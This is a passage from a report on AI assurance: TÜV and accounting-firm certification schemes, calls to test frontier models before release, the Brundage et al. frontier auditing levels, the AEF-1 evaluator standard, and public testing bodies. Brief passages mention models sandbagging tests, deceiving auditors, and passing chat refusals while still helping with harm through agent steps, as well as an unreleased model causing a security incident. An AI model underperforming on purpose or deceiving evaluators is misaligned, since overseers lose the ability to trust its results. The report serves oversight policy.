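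Certificates and seals are meant for others to see. TÜV SÜD certifies management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 and offers certification under an IEEE programme on the ethical aspects of AI systems. TÜV Saarland's flyer *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) advertises a seal whose name means "tested AI application". The flyer's main selling point is trust, because the TÜV name is supposed to guarantee an independent test and make customers more confident in the product.

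The public test requirements for this seal draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. According to TÜV Saarland, the first step is to check that the product is an AI system and does not involve a practice the law bans. Any lawful AI product would pass this step, so the seal's value depends on the later steps, beginning with transparency.

#### The joint TÜV programme

The largest scheme of this kind, the TÜV companies' first joint certification programme for AI, starts in 2027. The companies presented it at a conference in Berlin on 26 November 2026, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, an announcement by their trade association, the TÜV-Verband. Three organisations took part in the pilot: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege, whose name refers to nursing care.

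*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that clients can choose among. The AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class. For AI Risk Coverage, the assessor looks at the risks specific to a use and examines documents and premises to see how the provider limits them. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it handles unexpected inputs.

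By this description, AI Assurance is the certificate that adds technical testing of the system. A provider could get AI Risk Coverage after a review of its paperwork and a site visit, and could then accurately call its product "TÜV-certified". Hesse says that a certificate has to show what the assessor checked. Offering three separate certificates helps with this, if customers learn the difference between them.

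| Service | What the client receives | Does the AI Act require an outside firm to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and gap assessment | Better-informed staff and a list of shortcomings | No |
| Penetration test | Findings, usually for the client's own use | No |
| TÜV SÜD's attestation | A statement that the product meets some or all general technical requirements | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | A management-system certificate | No |
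| Joint TÜV programme, from 2027 | One or more of three certificates | No |
| Assessment by a notified body | A certificate with legal effect | Yes, for some biometric systems and much AI in regulated products |

### Accountants and security assessors

Like testing firms, accounting firms are incumbents in this market. They have long checked companies' financial statements, and some also check their computer systems. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA, the American accountants' body. The paper argues that accountants are well placed to check AI as well, and many accounting firms already do. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, their services range from assessing how an AI system might affect people to testing whether a model meets set performance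 criteria.

Accounting and testing firms now also compete to issue the same certificates. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that Aprio, an American accounting firm, gained the kind of accreditation that testing firms hold. The security assessor Schellman was the first certifier to obtain ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

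#### The AICPA's joint offering

In October 2026 the AICPA began a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines a standard for AI agents with insurance for them. AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. The two organisations call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

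*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the two parts of the offering. SOC 2 is an established type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls, for example over who can see customers' data. AIUC-1 is the start-up's standard for how agents behave. Zeltser explains that a client might want both because SOC 2 does not cover the risks particular to agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation's management system rather than the agent.

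AIUC-1 involves a good deal of testing. Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to audit firms and holds the certificate itself, describes thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. That is a demanding schedule for products that change every few weeks. But Fieldguide was advertising its own success, and readers can tell little from the number of scenarios about how hard they were or how many an agent is allowed to fail.

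AIUC-1 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in who accredits the auditors. A certifier for the ISO standard normally answers to an accreditation body that has no part in writing the standard or selling the certificate. Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1 itself, so the same company promotes the standard and decides who may audit against it. If AIUC also insures certified agents, it has some reason to be strict, because it would share the cost of an agent's mistakes. It also has a reason to want many certificates issued.

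KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its AI agents certified to the AIUC-1 standard and is joining the consortium that helps shape it. In KPMG's announcement, a co-founder of AIUC said this opened the door to "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG were to audit other companies against AIUC-1, it would be applying a standard it had helped shape and had already met as a client.

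The consortium has over 250 members, who are heads of security at large American companies. These companies buy AI agents, so they have good reason to want a strict standard, but less reason to care about harm to people outside the transaction. The joint offering's stated subject is "business risk", which may leave out such harm unless the business is sued or loses customers over it.

The established firms also cooperate. The electrical engineering association VDE worked with the accounting firm PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, a Fraunhofer research institute and others on a German project to write a quality standard for AI (VDE's *MISSION KI* lists the partners). The project also provides an online portal to help companies use the standard.

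### Why the firms want the work

The established firms are large and earn their money from fees. SGS has over 100,000 staff, TÜV SÜD about 30,000, TÜV Rheinland 27,000 and TÜV NORD more than 14,000. TÜV Rheinland's yearly revenue is over €2.7 billion, or roughly €100,000 per employee. Such a firm sells its experts' time, so it grows by hiring more of them, raising its prices or finishing each job faster.

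SGS includes its AI services in its corporate plan, Strategy 27, whose motto begins with "accelerating growth". Under the plan, SGS aims to profit from several large trends, including rising demand for digital technology. In their announcements of AI services, neither SGS nor TÜV SÜD says how much revenue it earns or expects from them, so it is hard to say how much AI currently matters to either firm. Both would still have plenty of other work if the AI market fell short of their expectations.

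AI may also make assessments cheaper to produce. In July 2026, SGS (2026) described a system, built with CertX, that breaks standards and laws into requirements, matches a client's documents to them, and flags gaps and contradictions. Human experts make the final decision. SGS reports substantial time savings in controlled scenarios but gives no figures. If ordinary work shows similar savings, a firm could take on many more AI clients without hiring at the same rate, and checking compliance with each new legal documentation requirement would be more profitable.

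#### How legal duties create demand

The most direct demand comes from laws that require companies to get an outside assessment. Under the AI Act, this requirement will mostly apply to AI in products such as medical devices.

Testing firms also get work from laws that don't require an outside assessor. A company that must assess itself may still want training, a gap assessment or a second opinion, particularly if mistakes are expensive. In the Risk Navigator announcement, TÜV SÜD notes that breaking the high-risk rules can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It advertises the attestation as a way to prepare, under the heading "Deadlines are approaching".

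The omnibus has since postponed the high-risk requirements, and with them much of the compulsory work, but the firms can sell voluntary certificates in the meantime. In September 2026 TÜV AUSTRIA and TRUSTIFAI advertised certification that companies can get now, while the legal requirements grow (TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026)).

Accidents also help firms sell testing. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model caused a cybersecurity incident during testing, TRUSTIFAI issued a press release that presented the incident as proof of the need for professional AI assurance and linked to its own test catalogue (APA-OTS, *Cybersecurity-Vorfall bei KI-Evaluierung unterstreicht die Bedeutung unabhängiger AI-Assurance*, 2026). The incident was real and the argument has some force, as the next part explains, but the release was also an advertisement.

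#### Lobbying

The firms have tried to get the law to require more testing. While EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the firms' association, TÜV-Verband, asked them to make certification by a notified body compulsory for every high-risk system. Its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) argues that only an independent test can rule out the provider's conflict of interest. The association also wanted notified bodies to have extensive access to data such as source code and training data. It lost on its main point, because the legislators chose internal control for most uses on the high-risk list.

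The association's argument about conflicts of interest is fair, and it applies directly to the CV-ranking company that decides for itself how large an age gap is acceptable. But a notified body that the provider chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, which the argument does not remove.

The effort continued, according to Germany's public register of lobbyists. In February 2026 the association registered its work on the omnibus under a title ending in "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", or "on behalf of the testing bodies" (TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026)). It wanted workable procedures for designating notified bodies, clear rules on testing general-purpose models, and no reduction in consumer protection. In June, TÜV Rheinland made an entry with the same text, including a sentence about what the association wants.

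TÜV-Verband's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024) lists a high level of protection among its aims and describes independent third-party tests as an important contribution. The firms may well believe this, since people who have spent their careers inspecting things tend to think that inspection works. But the policies they recommend for public safety would also bring them more clients, so their recommendations alone are weak evidence that those policies are right.

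### The firms' case for themselves

The TÜV companies have a long record of inspecting dangerous technology. TÜV SÜD began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers, and its inspectors have since taken on cars, power plants and medical devices. Juergens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, describes how inspectors assume the worst, firing hailstones at solar panels, exposing batteries to extreme heat and driving over charging cables. Juergens writes that car owners dread the regular inspection, but that it lets people get into a car with little fear because someone has already dealt with the obvious risks.

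This habit and the knowledge of how things fail in a particular industry are the main things that carry over to AI. Suppose a factory lets an AI agent adjust the pressure in a chemical reactor. An expert on language models could measure how often the agent gives a wrong answer. An inspector of pressure equipment would know which wrong answers can burst a vessel, whether a mechanical valve would prevent it, and how long the operators would have to react. Someone has to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and most AI companies don't employ pressure-vessel inspectors.

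TRUSTIFAI's press release on the OpenAI incident contains a version of this argument. Its managing director, Thomas Doms, said that assessing individual models is no longer enough and that the trustworthiness of the whole system is what counts. TRUSTIFAI attributed the incident to the combination of the model, its tools, its permissions and the technical infrastructure. A test that graded the model's answers to questions would probably have missed that. The argument supports testing whole systems, but does not show which kind of assessor is best at it.

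Another advantage is accreditation, which shows that an outside body has checked the certifier. A specialist evaluator without it may be excellent, but outsiders often have only the evaluator's reputation to go on. The established firms also have premises and staff almost everywhere their clients do business. SGS has sites in 115 countries, so it could inspect the same type of robot at factories in Mexico, Poland and Vietnam without sending one team to all three.

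The firms do not develop frontier models, so they have no product of their own to protect. A developer that tests its own model must weigh a worrying result against a launch date and, often, a great deal of investors' money. A testing firm's only risk from a delayed launch is that the client may hold the delay against it.

The established firms' size may make them less dependent on AI clients. An evaluator whose only clients are three frontier labs would be in serious trouble if one of them left. A firm with 30,000 employees that also inspects lifts and certifies toys could lose every frontier lab as a client with little effect on its income. This seems to be the best argument for the established firms' independence, at least while AI is a small part of their income. The argument is weaker for a manager or AI unit whose targets depend on those clients, and for a firm that sells the same client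 other services.

In a statement to the German parliament for the association, Buehler also argued that an ambitious AI law could make Europe more competitive, because people need to trust a new technology before they will use it. The association has survey evidence that many Germans want outside checks. In a representative forsa poll of 1,009 people aged 16 and over, 73% considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they would trust most to test AI for safety, 55% named independent testing organisations and 6% named the manufacturers.

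These figures come from a TÜV study, and they measure trust rather than performance. A person who trusts the TÜV because it found worn brakes on an old car can't tell from that whether it can find a hidden flaw in a language model. Still, the low figure for manufacturers suggests that self-assessment won't satisfy the public.

### The call to test frontier models before release

In September 2026 the TÜV companies called for independent safety tests of language models such as ChatGPT before they reach the market, according to the news report *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (17 September 2026). EU law gives notified bodies no role in this part of AI, and the companies were asking for one, or at least for a system of testing. The report also records the view that involving testers only during development is not enough.

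Four days later the TÜV-Verband set out the demand in a press release. It wants compulsory tests for frontier models before they go on the market. Dirk Stenkamp, the association's president, justified this by saying that recent security incidents had shown the dangers of new models. The association also asked for stronger market surveillance in the EU, binding international safety rules, and more resources for the Commission's AI Office and for a new German institute for AI safety and security in Berlin. It had welcomed the plan for the institute earlier in the year, when it called for close ties between research and practice.

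Requiring a certificate before release would be a considerable change, since developers now need none. A developer with a finished model and a competitor close behind would have to wait for the result, so how long the test takes would matter almost as much as what it covers.

The association and TÜV AI.Lab followed with a white paper in the autumn. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* summarises its demands as independent tests, home-grown testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. *Frontier-KI*, a 3 November article in the trade magazine *manage it*, gives more detail and stresses that the paper is a political demand and that no general duty to test is in force.

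According to *manage it*, assessors would evaluate a model during development, before release and while it is in use. They would look at its abilities, its safeguards and the real conditions of use together. Germany and Europe would need the expertise to judge the risks of AI models themselves, including models from companies elsewhere. Where AI runs in industrial plants, transport or energy supply, independent testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of those sectors.

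The testing companies would earn money from much of this. Stenkamp, elected president of the TÜV-Verband in 2026, is also chief executive of TÜV NORD, which has been developing tests for language models. If the law required a test before every release of a frontier model, his company could be among those selling it.

The association answers that its members need not do the testing. Public authorities could do it, or independent testing organisations could do it under a public mandate. In the first case, the firms might earn nothing from the tests. In the second, they would earn fees, but the developer would presumably no longer choose its own tester, which would remove one of the main problems with the client-pays model. The request for more money for the AI Office and the Berlin institute also counts in the association's favour, since both could end up doing work its members want.

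The white paper gives the firms a more secure role than the September release does. Authorities could test the models themselves, but few have inspectors who know both turbines and neural networks, and the paper relies on independent testing organisations for that sector knowledge. Even if the state tested every frontier model, the firms could still expect work when those models were built into power stations or trains.

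## The case for specialist auditors of frontier AI

The TÜV companies want established testing organisations to help examine frontier models. Others think the job needs a new kind of auditor with deep knowledge of the technology and access to what frontier labs keep secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditor would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information".

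The paper has 48 authors, who do not necessarily agree with all of it. Some work for METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models. Others work for AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, and one works for UL Solutions, an established testing firm. Several of these organisations could win work if labs adopted the proposal, so they have much the same interest in it as the TÜV companies have in compulsory testing.

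The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported its launch in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to work out how to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal.

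### Why published information is not enough

Frontier labs already publish system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks. But a reader often can't tell how the lab ran a test, whether the result would hold outside the test, or whether someone softened or left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues think labs should publish more, but some details need to stay secret. For example, explaining precisely how a lab's filters catch questions about nerve agents would show people how to get past them.

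The authors expect secret information to become more important. Labs may use their most dangerous models only internally, where no outsider can try them. When several models work together on a problem, the final answer reveals less about how they reached it. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging), which is hard to detect from the answers alone.

A lab's own staff can see all this information, but the paper argues against relying on them alone. Developers cannot foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and close colleagues may stop questioning one another's assumptions. The lab also wants to release its model quickly, so managers may press the safety team to test less or approve the release early.

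The paper cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as evidence that outsiders help. These government bodies found problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for the private auditors the paper favors. The paper argues that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace. Under its proposal, governments would instead set minimum rules and oversee the auditors.

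### Why the auditor should examine the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor might test a lab's main chatbot and find it safe while the lab's researchers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. A correct finding can also go out of date if the lab gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter. A system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe on their own. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help carry it out as part of an agent that works through many small steps. Finally, the public product may be secure while the lab's storage for the model is not. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the lab's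 safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

The authors therefore want auditors to examine a lab's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Records of hardware use can reveal a large undisclosed training run. To assess governance, an auditor would find out who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written policy when a deadline is close.

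The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would leave out wider effects on society, such as changes to the economy.

Someone still has to combine the evidence into a judgement about the company, and the authors say the method for doing so needs more research. The auditor also needs criteria to measure the company against. According to the paper, no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed, and current laws mostly require a lab to have a safety policy without specifying much of what it must contain. Until that changes, an auditor would often be checking whether a lab follows a policy it wrote itself, which is useful to know, but a lab with a weak policy could pass.

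### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust. The costs and dates below are the authors' estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost | When it could be feasible |
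|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
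| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the experts who designed the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

Suppose a lab claims that its new model gives no useful help with cyberattacks and that it followed its own rules for releasing the model. At AAL-1, an auditor would run its own tests on several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. It would see the model's written reasoning, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. After three weeks, it might report finding no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of attack. It would have little basis for claims about the lab's other models, and it would have to accept the lab's account of how it trained this one. The authors acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit.

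At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the lab's tests, read the records of the release decision and interview staff in several departments. It would also check that the model it tested is the one customers use. It could then conclude that the lab had reported its test results accurately and had followed its rules for this release. An audit like this can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a lab determined to hide a second model could probably still do so.

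An auditor at AAL-3 would have full access to every model and could examine any part of the company. It would follow major decisions as the lab made them. It could state that the lab had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because it would have accounted for the lab's use of computing power.

AAL-4 is for people who assume that the lab will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams would inspect data centres at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. The authors borrow these methods from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need them to verify an agreement on AI safety.

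They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. So the audits they thought feasible, or nearly so, were suited to finding mistakes rather than fraud. Price is probably not the main obstacle, because a large lab can afford several million dollars a year. The harder problems are protecting the lab's secrets, proving that the lab has left nothing out, and monitoring systems that can change within minutes.

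The model may also deceive the auditor. The authors thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan well enough to undermine an audit in a sophisticated way, and at least that much time has now passed. AAL-2 includes checks for sandbagging, but the higher levels are meant to rule out sophisticated deception by people or machines.

### Who assesses frontier labs today

In the paper's survey of outside assessment around the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. TÜV SÜD is many times larger than all of them combined, though probably few of its staff could test a language model.

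Most private evaluators focus on one kind of risk or method. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests whether models could help people cause biological harm, and Transluce examines what happens inside a model. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards, for example by trying to persuade a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The authors knew of no outside assessment of a frontier lab's safety culture, though they consider such an assessment an essential part of an audit.

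Outside testing is voluntary for the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers but does not usually name them. The authors had heard of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of specialists could therefore excuse a lab from outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, also leaves room for choice. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use such assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or add to their own work.

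#### Terms of access

An evaluator normally works under a confidential contract negotiated with the lab. It rarely gets more than a few weeks and sometimes gets only days. Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, though a few get more access. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the amount of access shapes an evaluator's whole method.

Even simple access can be unreliable. According to Brundage and colleagues, a lab may update the model halfway through an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when its computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Labs also often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions, and a good score means very little if a later model has already seen them.

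#### What evaluators may publish

Labs have considerable influence over whether and when evaluators publish. In some system cards, labs name the outside evaluators, but in others they disclose only that outside evaluators were involved. Evaluators such as METR and Irregular sometimes publish a fuller account, but the public usually learns little about how evaluations were done.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report shows what an auditor can do on better terms. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and METR reviewed its methods and evidence. METR also read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR staff co-wrote their paper.

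#### Developments since January 2026

More guidance has appeared since the survey. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers guidance to outside evaluators, so a company under assessment is advising its assessors. In July an international network of government institutes issued advice on automated tests, in which software scores a model's answers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists third-party evaluators among its intended readers.

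Evaluators have also continued to test models before release. SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its own report on GPT-5.5. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May workshop on checking AI development, describes a system of independent auditing as only "beginning to emerge".

### The AEF-1 standard

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. It covers the conditions evaluators work under, whereas a product standard would set the score a model needs to pass.

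As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 does not allow an evaluator's payment to depend on the results. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. They choose their own methods rather than simply confirming tests the developer selected. Their reports should identify the evaluator, what it examined, and any limits on its access or on what it could publish.

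SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the rules by asking for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release and another without safety training or filters. It also states in its public report if its access was too limited to judge something important. It asks some companies to pay for their assessments, accepts no funding for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applied.

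SecureBio shows a developer its report before publication so the developer can point out confidential business information. The developer cannot remove a result just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm, and states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a private set of test tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the private ones, it may have seen the other tasks during training. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, which makes it harder for the company to quote only the favorable findings.

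The rules work well against a developer that wants to bury a bad result, but less well against an evaluator that doesn't look hard enough to find one. Even when a report discloses that the evaluator depends on the developer's money, readers have to guess how much that affected the work. The evaluators also wrote the rules for themselves. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check, among other things, whether assessments follow the rules. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for similar openness, proposing that evaluators disclose their methods, the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest.

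### How independent the specialists are

Specialists often depend on the labs for access, and a lab can deny it to an evaluator that has published a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this may pressure evaluators to soften or withhold findings, though they present it as a risk rather than something they have documented.

Funding is another source of dependence. Assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of donations and payments from frontier labs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the donations unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that labs pay into a common fund.

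AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers but does use their models for free, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability because they "know where the bodies are buried". He may be right, but employees of AI companies often own shares in them too. The sum is also small, since it would pay for at most seven AAL-2 audits at $1 million or more each.

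The specialists also share staff and social ties with the labs. Brundage led two teams at OpenAI and now advises RAND and the research group Epoch AI, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. Such careers are hard to avoid in a new field, since people who have worked at a frontier lab know best where to look for problems. But a few hundred people do most of the work in this field, so an evaluator may end up judging former colleagues or a company they hope to work for. Accountants and certifiers worry about the same problem, which they call a familiarity threat.

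#### The authors' safeguards

To address these objections, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction. A long period would exclude many of the few qualified people, so the proposal would let someone who had recently left a lab do a narrow technical task under another auditor's direction. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any shares they own.

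The authors also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Rules in other professions often treat dependence as a concern once one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that served five frontier labs equally would get 20% from each, so it would exceed both thresholds even with every lab as a client. The authors suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also do other kinds of work. The second option favours the established firms, which already have thousands of other clients. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the companies being audited.

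#### Consortia of firms and specialists

No single organisation has all the skills needed to audit a whole lab, so the authors expect several to share the work. A large accounting firm might examine how a lab decides to release a model while a security firm tries to break into its network. A specialist such as SecureBio could test the model for biological risks. One lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for all of it, much as a notified body must for its subcontractors under the AI Act.

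This seems a sensible way to combine the strengths of both groups. It could also make the audit less dependent on any one lab, provided the lead auditor has enough other business to survive losing that lab as a client. But it can be unclear who is responsible when there are many contractors. The paper recognises that a lead auditor might serve as a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work, and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

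#### Accreditation and the shortage of auditors

Under one proposal, the evaluation field would set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. People would first show that they understood AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality management. The programme could also train academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, so the rules would not exclude every newcomer.

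Demand for auditors may grow faster than such a programme can train them, now that six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. In January the authors thought the field could probably audit most frontier developers at the lower levels if it drew on more academics and other outside experts, but could not meet universal demand at the highest levels. Their description of AAL-2 already calls for accredited evaluators, although the accreditation programme was then only a recommendation.

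A programme run by the evaluators themselves would lack the separation that national accreditation bodies provide in the older testing trade. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

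## The case for public testing and publicly chosen assessors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier labs while governments oversee the auditors. Others object to any private body judging safety or rights under a contract with the company it judges. They see safety and rights as public questions because most of the people a bad decision would harm have no say in the contract. On this view, the state should test AI itself, or at least choose the firms that do.

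### The legal scholars' objections

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level, and in most cases the provider also decides when it has done so. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that a company should make this decision, because the people exposed to the harm may judge it very differently. For example, a company that ranks job applicants does not have to ask older applicants how large a gap between them and younger applicants they would accept.

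Standards could limit the provider's freedom, but private organisations write those too. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that the most important actors under the first draft were CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations it never mentioned. A company could interpret the law for itself, but following a standard is cheaper and safer, so the rules companies follow in practice would come from the standards committees. Writing those rules involves value judgements. Even a committee writing a safety standard for trampolines has to decide how much risk to a child is tolerable. Consumer groups struggle to take part in this work, and the European Parliament cannot veto the result.

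Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw a constitutional problem, because EU case law limits how far the Commission may hand its rule-making power to private bodies. They thought a law that left fundamental rights to private standards might provoke a challenge to the whole system.

Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can turn rights into technical standards. An inspector can measure a chemical in a toy, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the people affected and the employer's reasons, which a court would weigh case by case. Yet CENELEC's rules require a harmonised standard to contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". The engineers who write such standards are rarely trained in human rights law.

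Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not find notified bodies very reassuring. They describe them as mostly private firms that the provider chooses, and say that little is known about their work, partly because the bodies often outsource it. But they also criticize the draft for giving notified bodies almost nothing to do. These bodies explain the rules to companies and tell regulators how the rules work in practice, and regulators lose that knowledge if providers assess themselves.

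#### How far the evidence goes

Smuha and Yeung cite a study of toys by Larson and Jordan as evidence against self-assessment. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, which lets toy makers certify their own products, than in the United States, which requires third-party verification. The number of recalls also depends on how hard authorities look, so self-assessment may not explain the whole gap. The study also doesn't support public testers over private ones, because a private laboratory can be a third party.

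Advocates of public testing cite the scandal over PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, as evidence against private certifiers. A German notified body had certified the implants. The law allowed PIP to choose a procedure in which the certifier audited the company's quality system and did not have to inspect the implants. But a public inspector who followed the same procedure could also have missed the silicone.

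The stronger part of the argument is about authority. In the EU, a regulator must approve a medicine before it is sold, whereas the authorities that supervise most high-risk AI usually step in only when they have reason to suspect a problem. Smuha and Yeung call the AI Act's approach permissive rather than precautionary. Their criticism suggests that somebody accountable to the public should examine the riskiest systems before release, though they do not design a public testing agency.

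Defenders of the present system can reply that, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, a public accreditation body already checks the private assessors. This safeguards competence, but it leaves the judgement about the AI system to the assessor. Some people inside the industry also see room for improvement. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the testing firm TÜV Informationstechnik, argue for stronger independent and participatory oversight.

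### What public bodies do now

#### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest record of testing frontier models for a government. It measures what new models can do, looks for weaknesses in their safeguards and recommends fixes, usually before release. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests.

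The institute has often had very good access to models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). But the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and giving it that power would take legislation.

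The institute also cannot stop a release. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were illegal and that talks on further policy were continuing. The example is a little unfair to the institute, which concentrates on security risks, but it shows how much harm can fall outside a public tester's remit.

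#### The American center

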